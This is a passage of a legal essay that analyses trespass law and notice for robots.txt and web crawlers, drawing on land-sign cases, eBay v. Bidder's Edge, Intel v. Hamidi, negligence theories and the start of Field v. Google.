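The definition makes no exception for someone who has never heard of the rule and doesn't know what a purple stripe means. A sign or paint mark counts as notice if the owner put it where people would be likely to see it, even if a particular intruder didn't notice it. Lawyers call this constructive notice, which means the law treats someone as informed because of what was there to be seen. Actual notice means that the person saw or heard the refusal.

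Tennessee reaches a similar result through a defence. Someone accused of criminal trespass can argue that they reasonably believed the owner had consented. As Lee pointed out, they lose that defence if the owner has posted signs that are visible at all major entrances and reasonably likely to come to the attention of someone entering.

These statutes settle the form of a notice better than its scope. Oklahoma's statute, which Gorsuch cites, lists phrases an owner may use, including "KEEP OUT" and "NO TRESPASSING". Tymkovich read the same statute and still thought a visitor could take the sign as a reminder not to enter if forbidden, rather than as the prohibition itself. The statutes also deal mainly with crime. In a civil claim, an owner who never gave permission doesn't need to prove notice.

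### Signs that drivers did not read

English courts have considered unread signs mostly in disputes about parking. In *Vine v Waltham Forest* (2000), a driver who felt ill pulled into a private parking bay and got out to be sick. She came back a few minutes later to find her car clamped. There was a warning sign, but the trial judge found she had not seen it.

The Court of Appeal ruled in her favour. Clamping someone's car is a trespass to the car, even when it is parked without permission, unless the driver has consented to the risk of clamping, which requires knowing about it. The test was therefore actual notice, but Lord Justice Roch added that courts will normally infer knowledge if the notices are where a driver is bound to see them, such as at the entrance to a car park.

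*ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015) used a more objective test. Barry Beavis left his car for nearly three hours in a retail car park that allowed two hours free, and received a demand for £85. About twenty signs explained the limit and the charge. The UK Supreme Court held that he had agreed to the terms by parking there and had to pay. The signs were so large and prominent that any reasonable driver would have known about them and had a fair chance to read them, so Beavis would have been bound even if he had not done so.

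The driver in *Vine* had no permission to park, and the court had to decide whether she had accepted the risk of her car being clamped. Beavis had permission to park on stated terms, and he disputed the charge for breaking them. Neither case was about revocation, so it would be a mistake to cite *Vine* for the idea that an unread sign can't keep anyone out. The court was protecting the driver's car from the landowner, and her ignorance of the sign did not make her parking lawful.

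### Ignorance of the boundary and ignorance of the refusal

Ignorance has long been no excuse for trespass. In *Basely v Clarkson* (1681), a man was held liable for mowing a strip of his neighbour's grass and taking it away, although he believed it was his own. Under section 164 of the American *Restatement*, someone who intentionally enters another person's land is liable even if they made a reasonable mistake about whose land it is or whether they have consent, unless the person in possession caused the mistake.

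Whether an unread sign binds a visitor depends on whether the visitor already had a licence. The man with the scythe never had permission to be on the strip, so his state of mind made no difference. A postman does have permission to walk up an ordinary garden path. If the owner put up a sign last night and the wind blew it into a hedge before morning, the postman is still within the licence when he walks up the path, because the owner's land looks as open as it did the day before.

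Section 171 of the *Restatement*, which Tymkovich quoted in *Carloss*, covers how much the postman has to know before the licence ends. Consent ends for a visitor who "knows or has reason to know" that the owner has revoked it. A visitor has reason to know if he has information from which a person of reasonable intelligence would infer the revocation. This test is less demanding than the one in the 1817 treatise, because the owner doesn't have to prove that the visitor read the board. But the visitor has no general duty to look for one.

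The same rule would explain why Mr Z's sign bound the two New Zealand officers when his email did not.

### When a posted notice works

A notice has to be on the route that visitors ordinarily take, where they will meet it before they go in. An Idaho appeals court held in *State v. Howard* (2013) that one very small sign, more than a mile from the house, had not revoked the licence. The Idaho Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in 1998, in a case also called *State v. Christensen* but unrelated to the one in Tennessee. There the sign was on a gate across the only public way in. Visitors can hardly miss a notice on a gate that they have to open. (A crawler's position is different, since it has to request robots.txt separately from the page it wants.)

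The wording also has to cover what the visitor is doing. In *State v. Dixson* (1988), an Oregon case, "No Hunting" signs did not bar people who had come for other reasons. The more firmly custom supports a visit, the more explicit the refusal needs to be, at least in courts that follow Tymkovich. A bare "No Trespassing" sign will probably bar someone from wandering across a field, but is less likely to bar them from knocking at the door.

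Mr Cosenza, a householder in South Australia, put up a sign on a pillar of his front boundary fence that forbade entry except by express invitation and explicitly revoked the police's implied licence, much like the mock sign in Gorsuch's dissent. Officers entered four times in 2015 to serve court summonses. According to Norman Waterhouse's *Knock, Knock, Who's Trespassing?*, Justice McDonald of the state's Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that the sign was clear and specific, and held that the officers trespassed by entering once they knew of the revocation. She awarded Mr Cosenza 10,000 Australian dollars for each visit. Robinson Gill's *A step too far* presents the 2026 appeal ruling as a decision on malicious prosecution.

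Cosenza's sign worked partly because the police had no statutory power to enter in order to serve a summons, so they depended on the licence he had withdrawn.

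## eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000): the land rule applied to a crawler

On 24 May 2000, a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge, a small company, to stop crawling the auction site eBay. Judge Whyte held in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000) that eBay could probably prove trespass to chattels. The order was a preliminary injunction, which holds only until trial, so he had to decide whether eBay was likely to win and might suffer harm that money could not repair, but did not have to settle the case.

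Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, ran a search engine for auctions. Its crawlers copied listings from more than a hundred auction sites into one database, so that someone looking for a particular doll could search all the sites at once. About 69% of the listings in the database came from eBay.

### Permissions and refusals

In early 1998, eBay allowed Bidder's Edge to list its auctions of Beanie Babies and Furbies, both toys. A year later, Bidder's Edge started to cover a wider range of goods. On 24 April 1999, eBay orally approved crawling of its site for 90 days while the companies negotiated a formal licence.

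eBay and Bidder's Edge could not agree on how Bidder's Edge should search eBay's site. eBay wanted it to query the site only when a Bidder's Edge user ran a search, which would reduce the load on eBay's servers and give more accurate results. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the site and keep a copy of the listings, because that made searches faster and let it alert users when an auction changed.

The 90 days ran out on 23 July. In late August or early September, eBay telephoned Bidder's Edge. Whyte described the call in one place as a request to stop posting eBay's listings and in another as a request to stop crawling. These requests differ because a company can take listings down while its crawlers keep visiting. But Bidder's Edge complied, and its permission to crawl had already expired.

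*Challenges to Meta-Searching and Deep Linking*, by the law firm WilmerHale, names AuctionWatch and Ruby Lane as other companies that eBay turned away. In October, Bidder's Edge learned that other sites were still including eBay's auctions, and on 2 November it announced that it was doing so again. eBay replied by letter on 9 November, calling the crawling unauthorised and a civil trespass, telling Bidder's Edge to stop accessing the site, and offering it a licence. The refusal was clear despite the offer, because a visitor who is told by an owner to pay or leave, and does neither, no longer has permission to be there.

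The companies again failed to agree on terms. By the end of November, eBay had blocked 169 IP addresses that it believed Bidder's Edge was using. Bidder's Edge got around the blocks with proxy servers, which made its requests seem to come from other addresses. eBay sued on 10 December.

Robots.txt is harder to place in this sequence. Whyte wrote that eBay used "robot exclusion headers" to announce that it did not permit unauthorised robots, and that programmers who wish to comply have their robots read robots.txt. He did not quote eBay's file or say when eBay had put it up. If the file was there during the 90 days, eBay had allowed Bidder's Edge to crawl despite it. Once that permission expired, the file presumably applied to Bidder's Edge again, as it did to any other crawler.

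Bidder's Edge knew that a site could use robots.txt to ask robots to leave. On 16 June 1997, more than a year before the company's site opened, its co-founder Kimbo Mundy exchanged emails about blocking with Peter Leeds, whom Whyte could not identify. One email recalled that early shopping robots had looked for a robots.txt file wherever they went and would "desist if asked". The reply said that "well-behaved robots" were still expected to check it, and raised a legal concern about a company that repeatedly checks a site and distributes the information for profit. Whyte attributed both emails to Mundy, probably by mistake, so it isn't clear who wrote which, but Mundy would have read both. The emails don't prove that his company's crawlers read eBay's file two years later, and Whyte did not return to them when he explained his decision.

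### About one request a second

Both sides accepted that Bidder's Edge accessed eBay's site about 100,000 times a day, or slightly more than once a second. They disagreed about how much of eBay's traffic this represented:

| Share of eBay's traffic | eBay's figure | Bidder's Edge's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | Up to 1.53% | At most 1.11% |
| Data transferred | Up to 1.10% | At most 0.70% |

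eBay's figures came from certain periods in October and November 1999. By 20 February 2000, on its own account, the shares had fallen to 0.74% of requests and 0.61% of data.

eBay put its damages at between $45,323 and $61,804 over ten months. Whyte thought the calculation looked flawed, because it assumed that the crawlers had run at their peak rate throughout and charged Bidder's Edge a proportional share of what eBay spent on its system. eBay had not shown that it spent a dollar more because of the crawlers. It could not link any breakdown to them either, and a witness knew of no complaints from users about slowdowns that aggregators had caused.

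eBay blamed Bidder's Edge for some of the gaps in its evidence. Within days of the lawsuit, Bidder's Edge had taken several servers out of use and reformatted their drives, destroying logs that might have shown when its crawlers were active. It said that the hardware had failed. Whyte thought a court might eventually infer that the logs would have hurt Bidder's Edge, but he refused to presume harm at this stage.

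### Conditional access

To win on trespass, eBay had to show that Bidder's Edge had intentionally interfered with its computer system without authorisation, and that this had caused damage. Bidder's Edge argued that nobody can trespass on a website that is open to the public. Whyte disagreed, writing that eBay's servers were private property and that eBay gave the public only conditional access to them.

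The judge thought Bidder's Edge had broken eBay's conditions because eBay did not generally permit this kind of automated access and told automated visitors so. Even if a crawler had permission to make individual queries, Bidder's Edge had exceeded that permission by making them repeatedly. eBay had also told the company several times that it was not authorised, and the company had used proxy servers to evade eBay's attempts to stop it.

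Whyte based the point about repeated queries partly on land law. He cited *Civic Western Corp. v. Zila Industries* (1977), a California real property case, for the rule that someone who enters with limited permission can trespass by exceeding it. This reasoning could apply widely, since search engines also make repeated queries and Whyte did not say how many would be too many.

He quoted the *Restatement*, under which an owner cannot recover even token damages for harmless meddling with a chattel. But he found harm in the use itself, because the crawlers took up some bandwidth and server capacity that eBay could not then use for its own purposes. On that view, almost any unauthorised request does damage, and trespass to chattels becomes nearly the same as trespass to land. The California Supreme Court rejected this approach to harm three years later in *Intel v. Hamidi*, during what the law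 firm Hogan Lovells calls the doctrine's "later contraction" in the state.

### Robots in a shop

eBay compared the crawling to sending an army of 100,000 robots a day into a competitor's shop to check prices. Whyte thought the comparison was vivid but inappropriate. Robots in a real shop would be trespassing on land, where an injunction is the normal remedy for a continuing trespass. For the comparison to match the facts, the robots would also have to make up fewer than two in every hundred customers, and the other customers would have to be unable to see them or notice any effect on their shopping. He accepted that robots like that might not threaten any irreparable harm.

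He then borrowed from land law anyway. If eBay were a physical auction house with limited seating, he wrote, it could apparently reserve the seats for likely bidders and seek an injunction against non-bidders it could not physically keep out. He acknowledged little authority for a preliminary injunction against a continuing trespass to chattels, but he thought a continuing trespass to a computer was more like trespass to land. Without an injunction, a trespasser could keep using someone else's system for as long as the lawsuit lasted.

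The auction house is a better comparison than the shop only if seats are scarce. A robot that takes the last seat keeps a bidder out, but eBay had no evidence that Bidder's Edge had kept anyone out. Whyte relied instead on a prediction that if he let Bidder's Edge continue, other companies would start crawling eBay too, until the system slowed down or failed. One of eBay's experts considered what would happen if 30 or 40 companies did so. If each made as many requests as eBay attributed to Bidder's Edge at its peak, they would add between 46% and 61% to eBay's traffic, which would be a serious burden. Another expert claimed that "only a few more" such companies would overwhelm eBay. The same arithmetic doesn't support this, since six crawlers of that size would make up only about 9% of traffic.

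The prediction that others would follow was at least plausible, because Bidder's Edge itself had resumed crawling after it learned that its rivals were crawling eBay without being stopped.

Bidder's Edge said that an injunction would reduce its value from $80 million to $70 million. Whyte doubted that the law should count a loss caused by having to stop a trespass. His order prohibited Bidder's Edge from using automated programs to copy any part of eBay's auction database without written authorisation, but it could still collect the same information by hand. eBay had to post a $2 million bond in case the injunction turned out to be wrong.

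### Critics and defenders

Bidder's Edge appealed, and 28 law professors filed a brief on its side. Their main objection, as Fischer reports in *When Animals Attack* (2001), was that Whyte had rejected every harm eBay alleged and then used possible future harm in place of the actual harm the tort requires. *Spiders and Crawlers and Bots, Oh My* (2001) makes the same criticism of both eBay and *Register.com v. Verio*, a New York case decided later in 2000 in which the crawler accounted for at most 2.3% of queries.

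This objection is strong against the finding of trespass but weaker against the injunction, because courts grant injunctions partly to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. The professors also called the prediction speculative. Fischer thought they went too far, since several other auction aggregators already existed and had good reason to crawl the largest auction site. But one of the professors, Maureen O'Rourke, persuaded him that there would never be enough of them to crash eBay, because most aggregators depended on advertising and there was only enough advertising money for a few.

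O'Rourke's argument does not apply to AI companies, which don't need advertising to pay for their crawlers. *In the Mood to Exclude* (Atkinson, 2025) cites a survey of 43 galleries, libraries, archives and museums. Thirty-nine had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those blamed crawlers collecting AI training data. Some noticed the increase only when it took their collections offline. Whyte's fear of many crawlers arriving at once was reasonable, even if eBay had not shown that this was about to happen to its site.

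Other critics thought eBay was more worried about competition than about its servers. *EBay’s Bot Block Is a Threat to Web Growth and Hurts Consumers*, a Los Angeles Times column published before the lawsuit, argued that successful bots would loosen eBay's hold on the auction market. Whyte suspected something similar and described the motion as partly a tactic to strengthen eBay's position in the licence negotiations. Under the land rule the owner's motive makes no difference, which is easier to accept when the owner is a householder than when it is a company with most of the market.

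Richard Epstein, a law professor who supported eBay, wanted the court to go further and apply the law of trespass to land, which requires no proof of harm. According to Fischer, he argued that owners who cannot exclude people cannot charge them, and will stop investing. Dan Burk, one of the 28 professors, replied that few websites exclude anyone, yet the web is full of information.

Albritton, in *Swatting Spiders* (2001), defended the ruling by comparing eBay to a hot-dog seller on a public pavement, who has not agreed to serve everyone who asks. He argued that eBay likewise kept its right to refuse visitors when it connected its servers to the internet. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a public site can't be trespassed on, but it has little bearing on harm. Albritton considered even a load below 2% large enough to count, while accepting that courts would have to set a minimum.

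Another federal court in California reached a different result in August 2000, in *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*. Tickets.com had crawled Ticketmaster's site and copied event details. The judge accepted that electronic signals could amount to trespass, but the claim failed at that stage for lack of evidence that the crawler had harmed or obstructed Ticketmaster's system. Helen Barnard, an English barrister who compared the two cases in SCL's *Trespass on the Web* (2002), thought English courts could adopt the American analysis. Leading English textbooks say that a claimant need not prove damage for trespass to goods, but there was so little case law that she advised website owners to bring evidence of harm anyway.

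The appeal court never ruled on the case. Bidder's Edge shut down its site in early 2001, and E-Commerce Times reported a settlement soon afterwards. Fischer says Bidder's Edge agreed to stay off eBay's site, pay an undisclosed sum and drop an antitrust claim. Whyte's opinion therefore remained a trial judge's provisional view, which other courts could follow or ignore.

### What the case decides about robots.txt

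After the settlement, eWeek's *no bots allowed* reported that the judge had relied partly on eBay's use of the robots.txt standard. This is barely true, because Whyte gave the subject only one sentence when he explained why the access was unauthorised. He said that eBay "explicitly notifies automated visitors that their access is not permitted". He treated the file as a posted notice that limits the public's permission, like a sign at a gate.

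The rest of Whyte's reasoning about notice depends on what eBay told Bidder's Edge directly, which was addressed notice (a refusal sent to an identified person or company). eBay's user agreement banned robots, but it was unclear whether Bidder's Edge had ever accepted it. Whyte wrote in a footnote that this did not matter, because eBay had expressly notified the company that its conduct was unauthorised. The same reasoning would have applied if eBay had never had a robots.txt file, so he did not have to decide what would have happened if the file had been the only refusal.

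There is some doubt about what eBay's robots.txt file said. Fischer quotes Danny Sullivan, a search engine consultant, who said that eBay had no robots.txt file restricting crawlers and that this showed "little concern about being crawled". This is hard to reconcile with Whyte's account, unless eBay changed the file or the two men were describing different things.

Bidder's Edge also showed that major search engines returned eBay pages in their results, and argued that they could not be obeying eBay's exclusion. Whyte replied that the search engines might have obtained eBay's consent, followed the robots.txt file or searched the site manually. If they had followed the file and still collected pages, the file must have left part of the site open to them. It is unclear from the opinion whether a rule named the Bidder's Edge crawler, whether the crawler fell under the "*" group, or whether any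 rule covered the auction pages it copied.

Albritton and Fischer filled the gap in different ways. Albritton treated robots.txt as good evidence of what the owner had allowed. A file that allowed crawling of certain pages would defeat a trespass claim over them, and an explicit refusal would be evidence of trespass. If there was no file, the parties would be "back to square one". Fischer argued that because most website owners welcome crawlers, courts should presume consent until the owner tells the crawler's operator to stop. He asked what would count as notice and what an owner should do if the operator is unknown, but answered neither question.

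Albritton's view is closer to the land cases on signs, though eBay might still have had to show that Bidder's Edge knew of the refusal or had reason to know. The 1997 emails would have helped eBay show this, since a company that knows robots are expected to check robots.txt can't easily say it had no reason to look.

Even some strong supporters of a right to exclude crawlers think that ignoring robots.txt should not be enough for liability. Atkinson argues that AI crawlers reduce a website's value by drawing readers away, and that this harm should be enough for trespass to chattels even if the server is unaffected. But he would impose liability for getting past adequate technical barriers, and he considers robots.txt inadequate because so many crawlers ignore it. Bidder's Edge would probably have been liable under his approach for evading eBay's IP blocks.

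eBay has since put a much more explicit refusal in its robots.txt file. Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) reports that the file now states in ordinary English that automated scraping and "buy-for-me agents" are strictly prohibited, along with any automated process that tries to place orders without human review. A sentence like that is not a directive that a crawler can apply under RFC 9309, so its legal effect would depend on whether the people who run the crawler had read it or had reason to.

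## Intel v. Hamidi (2003): why a refusal alone is not enough for computers

In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), three years after the eBay ruling, the Supreme Court of California took up trespass to chattels, a tort that it had not examined in any depth since 1946, according to Hogan Lovells. The case concerned email, not crawling, but it matters for robots.txt because Intel lost even though it had refused permission about as clearly as an owner can.

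### Six mailings and a written demand

Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, ran a group that criticised the company's employment practices. Over 21 months he sent six mass emails to Intel staff at their work addresses, each to as many as 35,000 people. He said he had built the mailing list from an Intel directory on a floppy disk sent to him anonymously. He offered to remove anyone who asked from the list, and did so.

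Intel blocked some of the messages, but Hamidi got around the filters by sending from different computers. In March 1998, Intel demanded in writing that he stop. He answered that his group had a right to communicate with willing employees, and sent another mailing in September. Intel's refusal was clear, and his reply showed that he had received it.

Intel sued for trespass to chattels. It gave up its claim for damages and asked only for an injunction, which the trial court granted and the Court of Appeal upheld. There was no evidence that the emails had damaged Intel's computers or slowed them down. Intel complained that employees had lost working time over the messages and that technical staff had spent time trying to block them.

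### Four votes to three

The California Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three. Justice Werdegar wrote for the majority that an unwanted electronic communication is not an actionable trespass to chattels under California law unless it damages the computer or impairs its functioning. Intel's computers had worked as intended. She compared the emails to an unpleasant letter, which may distress its reader without damaging the mailbox. Intel couldn't count the cost of blocking the emails as damage either, because then anyone could create the damage a tort requires by spending money to prevent damage.

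Intel argued that it didn't need to show harm because it wanted only an injunction. Werdegar thought that asking only for an injunction made Intel's position worse. Even in a case about land, where the owner doesn't have to prove damage, a court will not normally grant an injunction unless irreparable harm is likely.

Justice Brown, dissenting, argued that the damage rule stops owners from collecting token damages for a harmless touching, but that a court can still order the touching to stop. She relied on a land case, *Mendelson v. McCabe* (1904), in which a man had permission to cross someone's property if he closed the gates, but kept leaving them open. The court allowed an injunction even though the owner had alleged no actual damage, partly because the owner would otherwise have had to bring a petty lawsuit for every open gate.

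Brown also thought Intel had suffered a real loss. If it received 200,000 messages and each took six seconds to skim and delete, its staff would have spent about 333 hours on them. Justice Mosk, whose dissent Chief Justice George joined, would have counted the staff time and the blocking costs as damage.

The majority's rule has lasted. In a later California Court of Appeal case, Presiding Justice Manella cited *Hamidi* for the point that the tort requires injury to the claimant's property or "legal interest therein".

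### What the court made of eBay

Intel relied on Judge Whyte's remark that Bidder's Edge had deprived eBay of whatever server capacity it used, however little. Werdegar wrote that the remark, taken in isolation, did not correctly state California law or American law generally. Federal courts must follow a state's highest court on that state's law, so a website owner in California can no longer rely on the remark.

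She did not say that Whyte had reached the wrong result. She treated threatened harm as the basis of his decision, since he had found that the crawling would probably impair eBay's system if other companies copied it. She explained *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com* in the same way, because the crawler there used very little capacity and the judge did not expect many others to copy it. But she thought a federal magistrate judge had misread *eBay* in *Oyster Software v. Forms Processing* (2001) as holding that any unauthorised use of a computer is enough.

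### Why a server is not land

Richard Epstein, who had wanted the land rule for eBay, asked for it again in a brief for several industry groups on Intel's side. He accepted that people can move a server around a room, but argued that it must stay at a known internet address to be useful. Werdegar replied that a telephone must also keep its number, yet nobody thinks an unwelcome call is a trespass to land.

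She next explains that Intel would have lost even if its servers had been land, which further weakens the comparison between robots.txt and a sign at a gate. In California, an intangible intrusion such as an electromagnetic signal is not a trespass to land unless it physically damages the property, though it may be a nuisance. To avoid this rule, a court would have to imagine Hamidi's emails as tiny messengers rushing through the hallways of Intel's computers. A crawler's requests are also signals, so a website owner would face the same difficulty.

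Epstein answered in *Property Rights on the Frontier* (2005), a collection of symposium papers from the Journal of Law, Economics & Policy. He argued that the law makes landowners put up with stray radio signals, and forbids them to block the signals, because everyone gains from radio and nobody could broadcast if each landowner had a veto. Intel, by contrast, was free to block Hamidi and got nothing in return for carrying his mail. This is a good reason to treat the two situations differently, but it is an argument for changing the law. Werdegar was unwilling to change it while scholars disagreed so sharply about the consequences, and she left the question to the legislature.

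### What an ignored refusal proves

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* distinguishes between committing a trespass to a chattel and being liable for it. Under section 217, a person commits the trespass by intentionally taking a chattel from someone else's possession, or by intentionally using or meddling with it. Section 218 makes the trespasser liable only if one of four kinds of harm follows.

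Suppose that a robots.txt file disallows the whole site to every crawler, and that a crawler reads the file and fetches 500 pages anyway. The owner's claim would look like this:

| What the owner has to show | Does the ignored refusal help? |
|---|---|
| Intentional use of the server | Slightly, though the operator was running the crawler on purpose anyway |
| No consent | Yes, if the operator knew of the refusal or had reason to know |
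| And one of these harms: | |
| The owner lost possession of the server | No |
| The server's condition, quality or value suffered | No |
| The owner lost the use of it for a substantial time | No |
| The possessor suffered bodily harm, or harm to a person or thing in which they have a protected interest | No |

Werdegar quoted an official comment saying that a loss of use counts only if it lasts long enough for someone to estimate the resulting harm. Five hundred requests that each occupy a server for a few milliseconds will not meet that test, so an owner who sues over crawling has to plead some strain on the servers, as Reddit did against Anthropic in 2025.

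The *Restatement* illustrates the rule with a child who climbs on a stranger's large dog and pulls its ears. The dog is unhurt, so the child isn't liable. The result would presumably be the same if the owner had posted a sign that said "do not touch".

The comment adds that the dog's owner doesn't need a lawsuit, because the owner may use reasonable force to prevent even harmless interference. David McGowan, in the same Journal of Law, Economics & Policy symposium, complained that critics of the computer cases tend to omit this sentence when they quote the comment. He argued that it shows owners have a legal interest in keeping others off their chattels, even though they can't recover token damages for harmless interference.

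For a website, reasonable force presumably means blocking the crawler. Mosk thought a court should step in when blocking fails, as it had for Intel, because the owner then has no other protection. I think this is the dissenters' best argument, but it does little to help an owner who has only published a robots.txt file. The file doesn't block crawlers, so the owner hasn't yet tried the remedy that is supposed to make a lawsuit unnecessary.

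### One crawler and a thousand

Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and its readers make 600. A crawler that ignores the site's robots.txt file but makes only one request a second uses 0.1% of the server's capacity, and no reader has to wait. Under *Hamidi*, the owner has no claim against the crawler's operator on these facts, even if the owner has repeatedly told the operator to stay away.

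Suppose that a thousand companies each run a crawler like this. The server receives 1,600 requests a second but can answer only 1,000, so 600 have to wait or fail, which is plainly an impairment. Yet each company can truthfully say that without its crawler there would be 1,599 requests and the server would still be overloaded. The server reached its limit with the 400th crawler, but it would be strange to blame the 401st for arriving late while excusing the others.

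In *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), an English case about an obstructed right of way, Lord Justice James observed that one wheelbarrow left in a passage may inconvenience nobody, while a hundred may be a serious obstruction. None of the hundred owners could defend himself by saying that his own barrow did no harm. That was a nuisance case, so it doesn't settle how trespass to chattels works, but the reasoning fits crawlers rather well because each company contributes to the harm they cause together.

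*Hamidi* allows an owner to act earlier, against the first crawler, if others are likely to follow. Brown objected that this test would have favoured Intel too, since its system would also suffer if enough people did what Hamidi did. The majority answered that Intel had not shown that anyone was likely to copy him. An owner whose logs already record hundreds of AI crawlers could much more easily show that others are likely to follow.

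The rule is still odd for the company that runs the first crawler. The company's liability depends on what strangers will probably do, and it can't see how much spare capacity the server has. Mosk similarly complained that someone sending email can't know when a mailing will overload the system.

### Epstein against Burk and Lemley

In *Cybertrespass* (2003), Epstein considered the hard question to be whether new technology should ever lead courts to abandon the presumption that a deliberate trespass is a wrong. He developed the case for keeping that presumption in his 2005 paper. He argued that the law can ignore harmless contact with dogs and chairs because their owners can easily move them out of the way, but the owner of a server can do that only by taking it offline. He therefore thought a website was more like a shop beside a public highway, and that a "keep off" sign should bind visitors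 even if they do no damage. He expected most sites to stay open because they benefit from visitors, and the rest to negotiate with whoever wanted access.

According to Lemley (2002) in *Place and Cyberspace*, Dan Burk thought that judges said "trespass to chattels" but applied the broader rules for land. Burk preferred nuisance, which would let a court stop uses that burdened a server unreasonably and allow socially beneficial ones even if the owner objected. Epstein replied that courts are not competent to decide which messages are beneficial enough. His objection is strong for emails like Hamidi's but weaker for crawlers, because a court can at least measure the load, though it would still have to decide how much a search index or training data is worth.

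Mark Lemley disputed the idea that people enter websites at all. A visitor's computer sends a request, and the owner's server sends back the page because the owner set it up to. On this view, an owner whose robots.txt disallows a page but whose server still sends it to the crawler has given contradictory answers. Epstein replied that courts know how the machines work and that ordinary people still call it entering, which doesn't really answer Lemley's objection. A better reply is that a shop does not lift a customer's ban when its automatic doors open for him.

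Lemley also warned, in a brief that Werdegar quoted, that under a land rule hundreds of millions of internet users would need advance permission from everyone they contacted. McGowan called this kind of argument a straw man, because judges in cases like *Hamidi* had not demanded advance permission. He has a point, since land law also lets people walk up a path and knock without it.

The warning applies more strongly to posted notices, which visitors have to find and read. Dan Hunter, another law professor, asked whether he would have to study the terms of every email system before he sent someone a joke. Robots.txt largely avoids that problem, because a program can read the file in a fraction of a second. But it doesn't reduce the burden of negotiating, which worried Lawrence Lessig. A company that crawls ten million sites can't negotiate with each one individually in the way Epstein had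 in mind.

Most academics agreed with Burk and Lemley. Bellia, who defended a version of the owner's right to exclude, acknowledged that the "vast weight" of scholarship opposed it. The blog post *Against Cyberproperty* (2008) argued that networks work only through contact with other machines, so a rule against harmless contact suits them badly.

### English law

Brown cited English textbooks as evidence that authorities disagree about whether an owner can claim token damages for a harmless trespass to a chattel. According to *Salmond and Heuston*, any unauthorised touching or moving of a chattel is actionable without proof of damage. According to *Winfield and Jolowicz* and *Clerk and Lindsell*, harmless contact is actionable only if it is intentional. This limit would rarely help a crawler's operator, whose requests are intentional. Brown also cited a 1991 North Carolina appeals court decision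 that did not require damage.

If the textbooks are right, an English website owner might win at least token damages on facts like Intel's. The owner would have to persuade the court that a request sent over a network touches the server, since the rule covers touching and moving things. That uncertainty is another reason to follow the barrister Helen Barnard's advice and bring evidence of harm.

### Who possesses a rented server?

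Intel possessed its own machines, but many website owners rent capacity from a cloud company that keeps the hardware in its own data centres. Section 218 makes a trespasser liable to "the possessor", which raises the question of who can sue.

A customer who rents a whole machine and controls it might qualify. But many customers rent a virtual server, a share of a machine that also serves other people, and it is hard to say that they possess any particular chattel. The cloud company possesses the machine but has little reason to sue, because it has agreed to carry its customers' traffic and may earn more when traffic increases.

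With cloud hosting that adds capacity automatically, heavy crawling may also lead to a larger bill instead of a slower site. That bill is the kind of measurable loss Intel lacked, but it falls on the customer, not the server's possessor. The customer could argue that its right to use the capacity is a "legal interest" in the server, to use Manella's phrase. A court would have to be fairly generous to accept that, because the customer has a contract for a service and may not know which machine it is using.

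### Negligence instead of trespass

Chang and He argue that a robots.txt file barring all robots from the whole site can't form a contract, because it offers the crawler nothing to accept. They say it works instead like a "no trespassing" sign. They consider it strong evidence that the owner did not consent, but recognise that harm is often the hardest element to prove.

Their solution is for courts to hold that a crawler's operator owes website owners a duty of care. They rely on *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), an English case usually cited for a three-part test: the harm must be foreseeable, the parties must be sufficiently close, and the duty must be fair, just and reasonable. An operator would breach the duty by ignoring robots.txt, since reasonable operators follow it. The owner could then recover for harm to its reputation and for resulting financial losses.

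Negligence also requires damage. The proposal would make more kinds of harm count, but an owner who could prove only that a crawler had ignored robots.txt would still lose.

It would also be poorly suited to the losses that publishers care about most. Courts are reluctant to compensate for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from damage to the claimant's person or property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), which Chang and He cite, contractors cut a power cable to a factory. The factory recovered for the metal that spoiled in its furnace but not for the batches it couldn't make while the power was off. A publisher's loss of readers to a chatbot is much like the factory's loss of those batches.

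Chang and He concede part of this with their own example. Someone ignores a mathematician's robots.txt file, copies the proofs from her blog and sells them as a book. Copyright does not protect the proofs, the server is unharmed, and Chang and He think a negligence claim would probably also fail.

Chang and He's main example of harm that negligence law could cover comes from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. A user asked Bing Chat for the 15 heart-healthy foods in a Times article, but only three of the foods it listed were in the article. The list included red wine, which the article had said was not good for the heart. Chang and He argue that this would not have happened if OpenAI had not scraped the newspaper's articles. That may be true, but a chatbot trained on the same articles under a paid licence could have made the same mistake and damaged the Times's reputation just as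 much, so it's hard to see ignoring a refusal as the cause of the harm.

Negligence fits better when a crawler floods a small site whose robots.txt disallowed crawling. The damage is foreseeable, and the operator could easily have avoided it. But the site's owner can show impairment, so they can probably already sue for trespass to chattels under *Hamidi*. The proposal would add most where the operator didn't intend the flood, for example because a bug turned one request a second into a thousand.

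## Field v. Google and later copyright law: silence as permission, the file as refusal

Intel lost its trespass claim, even though it had plainly refused permission, because it could not show harm. Permission usually matters more in copyright law, where copying a protected work without it is infringement unless an exception applies, and the owner doesn't have to prove a loss. American courts treat a licence as a defence, so a search engine that says it had permission must point to something the owner did or failed to do. Several judges have therefore had to decide what website owners communicate when they use, or don't use, the standard signals to crawlers.

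A copyright licence permits copying, not entry. A bookshop customer has permission to enter the shop but not to photocopy the books. The copyright cases are still useful for trespass, because judges infer both kinds of licence from conduct.

### The author who left out a tag

Blake Field, a writer and Nevada lawyer, created 51 works over three days in January 2004. He registered the copyright in each, published them free on his website and later sued Google for $2,550,000, or $50,000 a work.

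Google's crawler stored a copy of each page it found, and the search results included a "Cached" link to that copy. Field claimed that Google infringed his copyright by sending a stored copy of his pages to anyone who clicked the link. He did not claim that crawling his site or storing the pages infringed it.

A site owner could prevent this in seconds by adding a "no-archive" tag to the page's code. The tag is separate from robots.txt and lets a search engine list a page without offering a copy of it. Field knew about the tag and chose not to use it. He also wrote a robots.txt file that allowed every robot to crawl his site, because he wanted search engines to list it. Judge Robert Jones found that Field had set out to "manufacture a claim" in the hope of making money.

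In *Field v. Google* (2006), Judge Jones of the federal district court in Nevada ruled for Google. He applied a test from a 1927 Supreme Court patent case, under which an owner grants a licence by conduct if the other party "may properly infer that the owner consents to his use". Field knew that Google would cache any page without a "no-archive" tag and chose to let it happen, so Google could reasonably treat that as permission.

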